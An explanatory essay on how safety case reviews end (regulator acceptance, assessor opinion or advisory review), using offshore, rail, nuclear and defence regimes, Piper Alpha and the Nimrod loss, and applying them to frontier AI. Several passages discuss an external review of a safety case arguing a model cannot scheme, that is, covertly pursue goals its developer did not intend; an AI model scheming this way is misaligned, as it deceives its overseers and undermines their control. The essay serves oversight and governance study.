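# Regulator acceptance or advisory opinion: how safety case reviews end, and which ending suits frontier AI

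## What is a safety case review, and how can it end?

In a safety case, an organisation argues step by step, and with evidence, that its system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines the term similarly for artificial intelligence, but the practice is much older. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry. Carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", which implies that a reader could decide it falls short.

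A reviewer reads the safety case, and the review can end in three ways. A regulator may accept the case, and the company cannot lawfully operate until it does. An independent assessor may give a written opinion that the company relies on when deciding whether to operate. Or reviewers may offer advice that nobody has to follow. The same document could go through any of the three, but the ending affects what the company may do afterwards.

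### Claim, argument and evidence

A developer might claim that its AI model cannot give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, and offer a trial as evidence. The developer recruits people with no laboratory training, gives half of them the model and the other half only an internet connection, and sets both groups written tasks that stand in for the hard steps of making a weapon. Suppose both groups do equally badly.

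The argument is the reasoning that connects this result to the claim. It has to show that the tasks resemble the real difficulties, that the participants tried hard enough for their failure to count as evidence, and that the model tested is the one customers will use. Any of these steps can fail even if the trial itself is sound.

Without the argument, a safety case is only a collection of test results. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in one published framework, which bases its claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. They compare this with aerospace, where engineers can call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. The absence of crashes in testing is only one part of their case.

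Reviewers therefore spend much of their time on the steps between test and claim. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. ("Scheming" here means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend.) They judged the tests by asking whether the tasks were a fair stand-in for the ability in question, whether the model reliably did badly at them, and whether doing badly meant that it would also lack the ability in real use. They also searched the argument for what safety engineers call defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might not hold.

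In Britain, the standard for "safe enough" is often that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must take every further precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"*: spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

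### Who takes part

The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for the system's safety, usually its operator. In the British offshore industry, the duty holder is the operator for a production platform and the owner for other installations. For an AI model, it would be the developer. The duty holder normally writes the safety case, or is at least accountable for it.

An independent assessor examines the safety case and gives a professional judgement on it. Independent means outside the project team, though not necessarily outside the company. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a set of European rail rules that Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, allows the assessor to be "external or internal". *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* are more specific, and bar the independent people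 who check safety-critical equipment and well designs from examining anything they are, or have ever been, responsible for.

The regulator is a public body with legal powers over the duty holder. It may review the case with its own staff or rely on the work of assessors. The public carries much of the risk but decides nothing under any of the three arrangements. What people outside the company can learn about a case depends on what others choose or are required to publish.

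### The three endings

| Ending | Who decides | If the reviewer says nothing | If the reviewer objects | Who answers for an accident | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's acceptance | The regulator | Operation may not begin | Operation may not begin until the duty holder mends the case and the regulator accepts it | The duty holder; the regulator may face criticism for having accepted the case | Varies by regime; acceptance does not in itself make the case public |
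| Assessor's opinion | The duty holder, in reliance on the opinion | The duty holder may go ahead, unless a rule or contract calls for a report first | The duty holder may still go ahead, though it may have to record why it disagrees | The duty holder; the assessor may have to defend the opinion | Often nothing; the report goes to the duty holder |
| Advisory review | The duty holder, or a regulator that asked for advice | The decision goes ahead without the advice | The decision-maker may follow the advice or ignore it | The duty holder | Whatever the reviewers and the duty holder choose to release |

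Responsibility for an accident differs little between rows, because neither a regulator's acceptance nor an assessor's favourable opinion transfers the duty holder's responsibility to the reviewer. The publication column is less settled than the others, because secrecy depends more on the industry than on how the review ends. Offshore, for instance, the duty holder must keep the current safety case on the installation and at an address in Great Britain, but this rule does not make the safety case public.

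The column on silence separates the arrangements best, because an objection can stop a project under any of them. A regulator's refusal does so by law, but a blunt opinion from a respected assessor may do it too, if the managers are cautious or worry about the opinion being read out in court. Even purely advisory reviewers can embarrass a company into waiting. When the reviewer is silent, perhaps because it has too many cases or is still waiting for documents, only the legal default applies. Under acceptance the system stays off, while under the other two arrangements the duty holder may, as a rule, switch it on.

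The default also determines who bears the consequences of a slow review. A duty holder that must wait for the review before operating loses money every week, so it has good reason to hand over whatever the reviewer asks for. If it can start operating without waiting, it gains little by answering quickly, and the public bears the risk of anything the reviewer has not yet examined.

British offshore law contains both defaults, so silence from the same regulator prevents a production platform from starting but allows a company to drill a well. The platform's operator must submit its safety case at least six months before starting, unless the regulator allows less time, and may not start until the regulator has accepted it. To drill a well, a company sends a notification, normally 21 days ahead, and may begin unless the regulator objects.

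Rail is a less clear-cut case. A company that makes a significant change to the railway needs a report from an assessor, and on the basis of that report it signs a declaration that it has controlled all the risks it identified to an acceptable level. An assessor who never reports therefore delays the change. But the company usually appoints the assessor itself, so it can presumably find another, which it could not do with a regulator. The company decides whether and how to act on the report, and must justify and document any disagreement with it. The term in rail law for the result is "safety acceptance", which is confusing because the company grants it to its own change. Some changes, such as putting a new vehicle into service, can also need a regulator's authorisation.

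A regulator without a right of acceptance may still have a power to prohibit, which lets it stop an operation that did not need its acceptance to begin. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* describes such a power for chemical sites. The authorities examine safety reports from the sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, tell the operators their conclusions, and must prohibit operation where the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. This power is strong, but a running plant can continue until the authorities reach that conclusion and issue an order.

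### One flawed case, three outcomes

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. Its safety case makes the claim about novices and biological weapons, and its evidence is a trial like the one above, in which people with the model did no better than people without it. The case has a serious gap because the trial used a plain chat version, while customers will get a version that can search the web, read scientific papers and run code. The developer has given no reason to think that the result applies to that version. Barrett and colleagues had a similar problem in practice when they could not tell from DeepMind's paper whether the "AI model" was the language model alone or also included its tools, memory and safeguards.

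Under an acceptance regime, the regulator's reviewer notices the mismatch in April and asks for a new trial. The developer can run one, or it can drop the tools from the release so that the product matches the evidence. Release on 1 June or any later date is unlawful until the regulator accepts a revised case. Release is also unlawful if the reviewer has noticed nothing by 1 June because she is only halfway through the file.

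If an independent assessor reviews the case instead and writes that the evidence does not support the claim for the version with tools, the developer's managers have that judgement on paper, and many would postpone the release. They may also decide that the gap is small and release on time. Under a rule like the one for railways, they would have to record their reasons, which could look bad after an accident. I suspect that much of the arrangement's influence on managers comes from that risk. If the assessor has not finished by 1 June, the managers can wait or go ahead, unless a rule or contract requires the report first.

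Under advisory review, the reviewers can report the same finding and the developer can still release the model, without replying or explaining why. The reviewers may publish their findings, unless they have signed away the right to, and customers or journalists may take notice. The DeepMind review was advisory, so nobody had to act on its findings. Six people spent about four person-months on it, found serious gaps in the evidence, and published their findings in April 2026. They could not establish whether the safety case had played a part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research.

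If no reviewer spots the gap and each finishes on time, the developer releases the model under all three arrangements. Acceptance might then be slightly worse than the alternatives, because official approval could reassure people who would otherwise have asked questions.

### How the idea reached AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies by which developers manage dangerous capabilities. Safety cases are attractive partly because they are flexible. As Feakins and colleagues explain, they belong to a style of regulation that sets a goal and leaves the duty holder to show how it has met it, which suits a technology without settled rules. They doubt, though, that AI safety cases have kept enough of the older practice. Engineers start a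 safety case early in development and maintain it until they scrap the system, while most AI versions concentrate on whether a finished model is fit to release.

Cases as explicit as DeepMind's are still unusual. The closest thing AI companies now commonly publish is a risk report, in which a developer makes an argument about how much risk its models pose.

Most of this work concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, so the boundary moves as models improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from November 2026, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. According to the report, the boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions that people give a model. The chat version and the tool-using version in the invented case might therefore fall on different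 sides.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. It may be extensive. DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model or for what, and Barrett and colleagues point out that Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Gmail and Maps. The imaginary developer's staff might well have been using the version with tools since February. A law that required acceptance before public release would not cover those four months.

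## What happens when a regulator must accept the case first?

On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform off the north-east coast of Scotland, and 167 people died. The day shift had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the open pipe with a metal plate that was too loose to hold gas. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Neighbouring platforms fed the fire because they kept pumping oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. Most of the dead had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for rescue, and smoke killed them there.

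Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that government inspectors had examined the platform too superficially to test whether it was safe. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One of the most important was that operators should write a safety case for each installation and submit it to a regulator for acceptance.

Barrell, then head of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, explained in his 1992 paper *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the safety case was meant to stop people from examining pieces of equipment or single activities in isolation. On Piper Alpha, for example, inspecting the pump alone would not have revealed the poor handover between shifts, the danger from the shared pipeline or the weakness of the refuge.

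Critics objected that formal acceptance went further than the rules for chemical plants on land, whose operators sent reports to HSE but did not need its acceptance. Barrell replied that the onshore reports only had to give information, while an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate. He argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not decide whether it had succeeded. But a regulator can judge a demonstration without making its verdict a condition of operating. Barrell gave a better reason for a binding decision when he argued that offshore workers need more assurance than workers on land because they live beside the hazard, far from help.

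Acceptance also required a much larger regulator. The government planned to raise the budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Barrell's division had about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, and it wanted about 400 by April 1994. It received well over 200 safety cases in the first round, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, and had a two-year transitional period to assess them. Without that period, every platform in British waters would have had to shut down until HSE accepted its safety case.

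### From design to decision

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. For oil and gas, HSE and the energy department decide together as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. Since April 2026 the rules have also covered carbon capture and hydrogen production at sea, and HSE decides alone on those activities.

An operator that plans a new production platform first sends the regulator a design notification. The notification describes the chosen design, the alternatives considered and the criteria for choosing between them. The operator must send it before submitting its plan for developing the oil or gas field, and early enough to act on anything the regulator raises within three months. The regulator must reply with comments or say that it has none, but it cannot refuse the design.

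Britain used to be stricter at this stage. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, explains that operators previously had to submit a full safety case for the design. New regulations replaced that safety case with the notification, which operators submit earlier and HSE considers but does not formally assess. HSE's comments still matter, because the later safety case must describe how far the operator took them into account, and HSE may refuse that case over a problem the operator did not address.

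HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a guide for its inspectors to the previous version of the rules, explains the limits of these comments. An operator may still be within the law if it considers a comment and then does nothing about it. But if it replies that it is too late to change the design, it may have broken the law, since that suggests it sent the notification too late.

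In the offshore scheme, the binding decision comes after the operator has paid for most of the platform, a weakness that the early exchange partly makes up for. Moving a control room costs far more once the steel is in place than when the platform is still a drawing. The legal test compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, so a change that was reasonably practicable at the design stage may no longer be so by the time the regulator can insist on it.

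The safety case itself is due next, normally six months before a production platform starts operating. For a mobile drilling rig, or any other installation that does not produce oil or gas, it is due three months before the installation moves into British waters to work. A production platform starts operating when drilling that might release petroleum first begins, or when petroleum first arrives on board, even if the crew is already living there.

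In the safety case, the duty holder must demonstrate that:

- its management system is adequate to ensure that it obeys safety law and controls its contractors
- it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system
- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- it has evaluated the risks, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control them.

The operator of a production platform must also summarise how its workers took part in preparing the case. HSE wants the case to be self-contained. The duty holder may cite supporting material, but the case itself must contain every essential part of the argument.

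HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) for assessing safety cases sets out a timetable in days from submission.

| Stage | New production platform | Mobile rig, or material change to an accepted case |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | Days 2–15 | Days 2–15 |
| Duty holder answers the assessors' questions | Days 17–104 | Days 17–59 |
| Managers take stock of progress | Days 85–120 | Days 40–66 |
| Specialists finish their assessments | By day 170 | By day 80 |
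| Assessment manager makes a recommendation | Days 171–175 | Days 81–85 |
| Decision | Days 176–180 | Days 86–90 |

In the initial review, an assessment manager sends back cases with little prospect of acceptance. The rest go to specialists, who each get written instructions on what to examine and do not have to reassess anything the regulator has accepted before. A specialist who finds a problem sends the duty holder an "assessment issue". The duty holder must answer it formally, and the specialist can return an answer that is not good enough. The specialist cannot complete the assessment until the duty holder has resolved these issues.

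One person manages the assessment of the case and another decides whether to accept it. Specialists may disagree with one another or with their managers. HSE's *Framework Diagram* on differences of professional judgement makes the case manager responsible for settling such disagreements by discussion, and provides for a formal independent review if that fails. HSE charges by the hour, so a case that needs several rounds of questions will presumably cost its author more.

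Under this procedure, the number of formal refusals is a poor measure of how strict a regulator is. The regulator returns the weakest cases within the first two weeks, and duty holders can fix most of the others while the specialists are still asking questions. A regulator that has never refused a case might be lax, or it might have spent six months correcting every case it received.

The regulator sets its own timetable. The law sets a minimum notice period for the duty holder but no deadline for the decision, and under the regulations a regulator's failure to perform its duties is not an offence. If the assessment runs late, the case manager can ask the duty holder to agree to a later date. The duty holder has little to gain by refusing, since it cannot start without a decision.

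A duty holder whose case the regulator refuses can appeal to the Secretary of State after going through the regulator's internal "pre-appeal" stage. The refusal stays in force in the meantime. Operating without an accepted case is a crime, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine or both. Under HSE's instructions to inspectors, the usual first step is an improvement notice, which is a formal order to fix the breach, but inspectors should also consider prosecution.

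### What acceptance certifies

HSE tells its inspectors that acceptance is a matter of professional judgement. It means that the document contains a reasoned case for health and safety but, in HSE's words, "does not mean that the installation is safe". HSE's legal adviser proposed three criteria for deciding whether a document contains such a case.

The case must contain all the factual information that the regulations require. If it contains evidence that the duty holder is breaking safety law in its control of major hazards, apart from trivial breaches, it must also include a plan to correct each failure. HSE can therefore accept a case from a company it knows is breaking the law in some respect.

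Finally, the demonstrations must not be deficient. A demonstration is deficient if the management system or the audits are unlikely to work. It is also deficient if the duty holder has identified hazards or assessed risks so poorly that its decisions have no valid basis, or if reasonably practicable measures could reduce the risk further.

HSE does not expect assessors to take that last condition literally, which would mean searching for every precaution the operator had overlooked and working out what each would cost. Its guide explains that to "demonstrate" means to show, not to prove, so evidence that looks sufficient on its face should be enough, and inspectors should rely on professional judgement "rather than extensive scrutiny". This fairly light method of checking a demanding test leaves a lot to the individual assessor.

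HSE also does not verify the case before accepting it. The assessors work from the document and the duty holder's answers to their questions, and they do not go offshore to check that the fire pumps match the description. A separate system of independent verification covers the safety-critical equipment. HSE treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious offence because it would have accepted the case on a false basis. In the invented AI case, a reviewer working this way would notice that the developer had tested the wrong version only if the developer's document described the tested version accurately.

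The first regulations required a case to show that the risks from major accidents were as low as reasonably practicable. Since 2006, a case has instead had to show that the duty holder will comply with the law on controlling those risks. HSE insisted that the standard was no lower, because general safety law already requires duty holders to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. But the change removed a specific requirement to use quantified risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the frequency and consequences of accidents numerically. Assessors now have to judge whether the duty holder chose a suitable method.

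### After acceptance

Once the regulator accepts a case, the company that wrote it, called the duty holder, must follow the procedures in it that may affect people's safety or the environment. Failing to do so is an offence. One defence is that following the procedure would have been worse for people's safety and there was no time to revise the case. Because these procedures become legal duties, the duty holder has a reason to describe what its crew will really do instead of making ambitious promises.

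A duty holder that wants to make a material change must send the regulator a revised case, normally three months ahead, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The regulations contain no general definition of "material", but they settle a few cases. Moving a production platform to a new location is a material change, while drilling or working on a well never is. Otherwise the duty holder must judge, at least at first, whether its change needs acceptance.

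Inspectors applied the same idea to building work, according to HSE's guide to the previous regulations. A company could start a major modification before HSE accepted the revised case, but had to wait for acceptance before operating the modified installation. Building early could save time, but HSE might later object to what the company had built.

The duty holder must thoroughly review the case at least every five years, even without a material change, and whenever the regulator tells it to. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* gives the aim as assuring the company, its workers and the regulator that the case remains "fundamentally sound". The duty holder does this review itself and sends the regulator a summary within 28 days. It needs a new acceptance only if it decides to make a material change.

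The regulator can also reopen a case it has accepted. It can direct the duty holder to revise particular parts, giving its reasons and allowing at least 28 days for the revision. If the revision is not acceptable, the regulator can suspend the whole case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation if it concludes the measures against major accidents are insufficient. The duty holder can appeal against any of these decisions but must comply in the meantime.

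A new platform stays off while the regulator decides, but one that is already running keeps operating until the regulator uses these powers. Acceptance is therefore strongest for new platforms. For older ones, much depends on whether inspectors notice that practice no longer matches the safety case.

### Australia's shorter timetable

In Australia, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) makes the same decision. The main purpose of the Australian regulations is to keep risks to people at or near offshore facilities as low as reasonably practicable. To be accepted, a case must have the required contents and be appropriate to the facility and the activities the operator plans there.

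NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) gives the assessment period as 90 days for a new case and 30 days for a revised one. The British timetable allows twice as long for a new production platform and three times as long for a revision. Unlike the British periods, the Australian ones are in the regulations, but NOPSEMA can extend them if it cannot decide in time, and the operator must still wait for a decision. The guide also warns that rejections and requests for more information can cause delays.

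The shorter periods suggest that reviewing an offshore safety case need not take six months, although they do not show how closely each regulator reads. Some of the work happens before the review period begins. NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment* policy calls for contact with operators from an early stage, and for a check that each submission meets basic requirements before the full assessment. As in Britain, a count of formal rejections would leave out cases that operators improved in response to questions.

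Once NOPSEMA has accepted a case, the operator may carry out only the activities that the case provides for. If a case covers production but not the removal of old equipment, the operator needs a revision before removing any.

Australia has recently strengthened review at the design stage. Its new regulations took effect on 12 June 2025 and included a mandatory design notification scheme, according to NOPSEMA's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*. NOPSEMA can ask for further information and must send written comments on anything that might affect the facility's safety. But it has no power to accept or reject the design, according to its *Design Notification Scheme Assessment*. In both countries, the regulator now advises on the design and then makes a binding decision on the safety case.

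### Nuclear hold points

Britain's nuclear regulator makes binding decisions much earlier. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may build or operate a nuclear power station without a site licence from the regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence does not entitle the company to switch on a reactor. Several of its 36 standard conditions let ONR set hold points, stages that the company may not pass without ONR's permission.

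Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, received its site licence in November 2012. The company still needed ONR's consent to pour the concrete base of the first reactor's main buildings. ONR gave that consent in November 2018, and the company began pouring the following month. There are further hold points during construction and commissioning, including one before the company loads nuclear fuel. At each one, the company must produce the part of the safety case that supports the next step.

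The operator still needs ONR's permission for some activities after a reactor starts generating electricity. It shuts the reactor down periodically for inspection and maintenance, and needs ONR's consent to restart it. It must also grade any planned modification by importance to safety, and ONR decides which kinds it must agree to first. The operator handles most small changes through its own procedures, so ONR's staff can concentrate on changes that could do the most harm.

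Hold points reduce the problem of the finished platform. If ONR finds a fault in the foundations before the company pours them, the company can still fix it mostly by redrawing plans. The company can also make its case in stages. It can justify the concrete years before it has test results for the cooling pumps, and ONR can review those results when they exist. Offshore, the regulator must decide on the whole installation from a single submission, although it has had a chance to comment on the design.

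The company may have to stop and wait several times while still paying workers and contractors. ONR also needs enough specialists to be ready at every hold point, and it may spend years examining a reactor design before anyone builds it. These demands would be hard to justify for a small gas platform with a conventional layout, but are easier to justify for a reactor, where each stage is expensive to undo and a serious accident could affect people far beyond the site.

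### Does acceptance move responsibility to the regulator?

Critics of acceptance often worry that it encourages a company to stop thinking for itself. Managers may treat the regulator's acceptance as proof that the installation is safe. The regulator, having accepted the case, may be slow to admit that it missed something. Hold points could make this worse, because a regulator that has approved the foundations, the pumps and the fuel may start to look like a co-designer.

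The law is fairly clear that accepting a safety case does not shift responsibility to the regulator. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* refer to the operator's "primary responsibility" for controlling the risks of major accidents from its operations, and for continuously improving that control. If the duty holder's activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, it must reduce the risk, if necessary by suspending the activity, and tell the regulator within 24 hours. This applies even if the activity was in the accepted case. The regulator's acceptance is also not among the several defences to criminal charges that the regulations provide.

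Cullen left responsibility with the operators because, in Barrell's summary, only they can develop and run effective systems for managing safety on their installations. A regulator in Aberdeen can read that the night shift will receive a list of equipment under repair, but the shift supervisor has to hand over the list. Barrell also thought writing a safety case was valuable apart from any review, because managers at every level would have to work out what could go wrong and how they would control it. A company that pays consultants to write the case and then files it away loses most of this benefit, and an assessor who sees only the finished document may not be able to tell that this has happened.

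It is harder to tell from regulations how managers behave after acceptance. A company preparing for a decision will naturally ask what the assessor wants to see, which may differ from what would prevent an explosion. Once the case is accepted, the people who wrote it may move to another project, and the company may give safety less attention even though it still has the legal duty.

HSE tells its inspectors that acceptance does not mean safety and involves no verification, which leaves the operator little room to claim that HSE checked everything. But these limits also weaken the assurance that Barrell promised to offshore workers. A worker who hears that HSE has accepted the safety case could reasonably suppose that someone from HSE had inspected the lifeboats.

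Inspection after acceptance does more to answer the objection than any statement about who is responsible. Because the duty holder must follow its own case, an inspector can take the case offshore and compare it with what the crew are doing. If the case describes weekly fire pump tests but the log shows that the last one was in March, the duty holder may be committing an offence even if every pump works.

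## What does an independent assessor's opinion do?

An independent assessor's opinion informs someone else's decision. On European railways, the company that wants to make a change decides. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* calls this company the proposer. The proposer may run trains, look after track, maintain wagons or manufacture equipment, and it remains responsible for the risk assessment throughout.

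Suppose a train company wants a computer, instead of a guard, to close the train doors. If the change affects safety, the company must first decide whether it is "significant". It considers how bad the credible worst case would be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor the doors in service or reverse the change. It must also consider whether several recent small changes to the same trains add up to a large one. If it decides the change is not significant, it records its reasons and needs no assessor. The national safety authority supervises how companies apply these rules, but the company is the first to decide whether an assessor will see the change.

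For a significant change, the company normally appoints an assessor, and must do so as early as appropriate. It then lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard and shows that each risk is acceptable. To do this, it can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new doors with a similar system that has proved safe in use, or estimate the risk directly. The regulation includes numerical targets for direct estimates. If a failure of the door computer could lead directly to an accident that kills one or two people, the company can stop reducing the risk once it has shown that the failure will happen no more than once in ten million operating hours. For an accident that could kill many people, the limit is once in a billion hours. The company must also guard against faults in the design itself, which failure rates do not measure well.

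The assessor may not tell the company which of these methods to use. It reads the company's documents to understand the change, examines the company's procedures for managing safety and quality, and checks whether staff followed them. Its report must describe the scope and limits of its work, any breaches of the regulation, its recommendations and its conclusions. For example, it might report that the company considered the risk of a coat getting caught in the doors but not a child's hand, which could be too thin for the sensors to detect.

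### When the company disagrees

The company may overrule its assessor if it records why. For example, it could write that platform staff will still watch the doors, then sign its declaration that the risks are under control. The regulation does not require the company to send its reasons to the assessor, publish them or get a second opinion. They stay in the company's files, where an inspector might later read them.

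The company's declaration can bind the national safety authority more tightly than the assessor's report binds the company. Some new vehicles and other major parts of the railway also need the authority's authorisation. When deciding whether to grant it, the authority must accept the declaration, and it generally cannot ask for more checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. There is no express exception for a company that signed the declaration despite its assessor's objections, although the authority could presumably use those objections to demonstrate the risk.

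Other assessors are also bound by the first report if the same system goes into use elsewhere under the same conditions and equivalent criteria for acceptable risk apply. Manufacturers therefore do not have to pay for the same assessment in every country, but a train can also enter service across Europe on the basis of a careless assessment.

The rules therefore control who may be an assessor. An assessor needs accreditation from a national body, or recognition from a public authority, and must meet an international standard for inspection organisations. It must understand risk assessment and the parts of the railway it examines. A body that recognises an assessor must check on it periodically, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the recognition. The European Union Agency for Railways describes the purpose as achieving "a similar quality of independent assessment". A train company can obtain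 recognition for one of its own departments, so the assessor need not come from another company. A national safety authority can also act as assessor in some cases if it keeps that work separate from its other functions.

### Auditors in defence and examiners offshore

In the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), the project team that buys or supports a ship, aircraft, vehicle or weapon hires an independent safety auditor (ISA), usually a small team, as the assessor. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (David, 2012), a presentation by a safety consultant and an MOD official, places authority and responsibility with the auditor's customer and separates auditing and assessment from advice. Someone who has advised a project on its safety case may later find it hard to judge the result impartially.

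The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives project teams more detailed instructions for handling disagreements than the rail rules do. The official formally responsible for safety should resolve the auditor's concerns before signing the safety case's summary report. An official who rejects independent advice must give a reasoned argument with clear evidence. If advisers keep raising a safety concern and the project keeps discounting it, someone more senior must endorse the reasons, and the dispute may go further up the organisation. Either the project or the auditor can ask the defence safety regulator to help with a difficult problem. These steps involve people who may care less about the project's deadlines. But the guidance refers several times to the auditor "if appointed", so some projects may not have one.

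In the offshore industry, the duty holder hires an "independent competent person" to examine safety-critical equipment, such as fire pumps and emergency valves. The examiner does the physical checking that the regulator leaves out when it accepts a safety case, but has no say in whether the installation may operate. For a new fixed platform, the examinations start before the design is complete and continue until the owner removes the platform.

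According to HSE's guide to the previous version of the regulations, the examiner has no legal duties under them. The duty holder must run an effective scheme of examinations, and inspectors can take action against the duty holder if the examiner lacks competence or independence. A person who examines a pump may not also carry out any repair the examination shows is needed. One company may supply people for both jobs if it has strong arrangements to keep them independent.

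An examiner can do this work well and still miss a serious danger. The fire pumps may deliver the flow that the safety case calls for, but the engineers who wrote it may have underestimated the size of the fire. The regulator's assessors are meant to catch that kind of mistake, though they depend on the examiner to find a rusted pump.

### What gives an opinion force

An assessor's opinion is more useful if the reader can tell how fully it supports the safety case. Financial auditors use standard types of opinion to show this. A clean opinion supports the accounts, a qualified opinion supports them except for stated problems, and an adverse opinion rejects them. Auditors can also decline to give an opinion if they cannot get enough evidence.

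These forms would suit the invented AI case, in which the developer tested a chat model but planned to release a version with tools. An assessor could give a qualified opinion that the trial supports the claim about biological weapons for the chat version only. If the developer releases only the version with tools, an adverse opinion would be clearer, because the trial supports the claim only for a version that nobody will receive.

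The rail regulation requires conclusions but sets no such scale. A manager could read a long report with a dozen recommendations and take it as approval, especially if the assessor has softened the wording to keep on good terms with the client. Signatures can be just as ambiguous. In the Ministry of Defence's guidance, to "agree" to a document is to confirm that it fairly represents the situation as far as the signatory knows, so an auditor who only agrees to a report has not declared the equipment safe. To "endorse" a document is to confirm that it meets policy and good practice, and to "authorise" it is to accept responsibility.

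Any of these opinions is less reliable if the assessor can't see all the relevant evidence. A rail company must give its assessor access to all the necessary evidence, but the company prepares the documents and knows what is missing from them. METR, a nonprofit that reviews AI developers' risk reports, also depends on what developers let it see. An assessor can compensate a little by listing what it asked for and did not receive.

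Publication lets people outside the company use the opinion. The rail rules provide for a public list of approved assessors, but do not require anyone to publish the assessors' reports. A train company that overrules its assessor therefore need not explain itself to passengers. Under MOD's guidance, unclassified safety documents should generally be available to other government departments, regulators and authorised public representatives, which leaves out most of the public.

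The greatest pressure on a company to act on an assessor's opinion probably comes from people who will not proceed without a favourable one. A customer can require one in a contract and refuse delivery without it. An insurer can refuse to cover a ship that has no certificate from a classification society, a body that inspects ships against its own technical rules. Rail regulators rely on a declaration that the company could not properly make without an assessor's report. In court, lawyers can ask managers why they ignored a written warning. If nobody outside the company is waiting for the opinion, managers who dislike it can ignore it.

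### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together. They sent a Mayday and turned towards Kandahar airfield. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that had no automatic extinguishers and could not be reached by the crew. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

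Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a two-year inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training reproduces the review's summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a duct that carried very hot air. The aircraft's manufacturers had created the danger in stages: they fitted the original duct in about 1969, connected more hot equipment to it in about 1979 and installed a permanent refuelling system in about 1989.

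BAE Systems, the successor to those manufacturers, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it, but they had photographs and recording equipment from the crash site. The British air accident investigators and the US Air Force Safety Center supported the main conclusions of the RAF's inquiry.

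The fire was preventable because MOD had already paid for a safety case that should have identified the danger. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work and the MOD team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence company that had once been part of MOD, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, the company had made only a vague recommendation for further work. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the results, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that they had deliberately not told MOD how many hazards were still open.

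The MOD team gave the project to a fairly junior member of staff, did not read the reports carefully and signed off the work. It then had to deal with the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". When a similar duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, MOD missed what Haddon-Cave later called a "wake up call".

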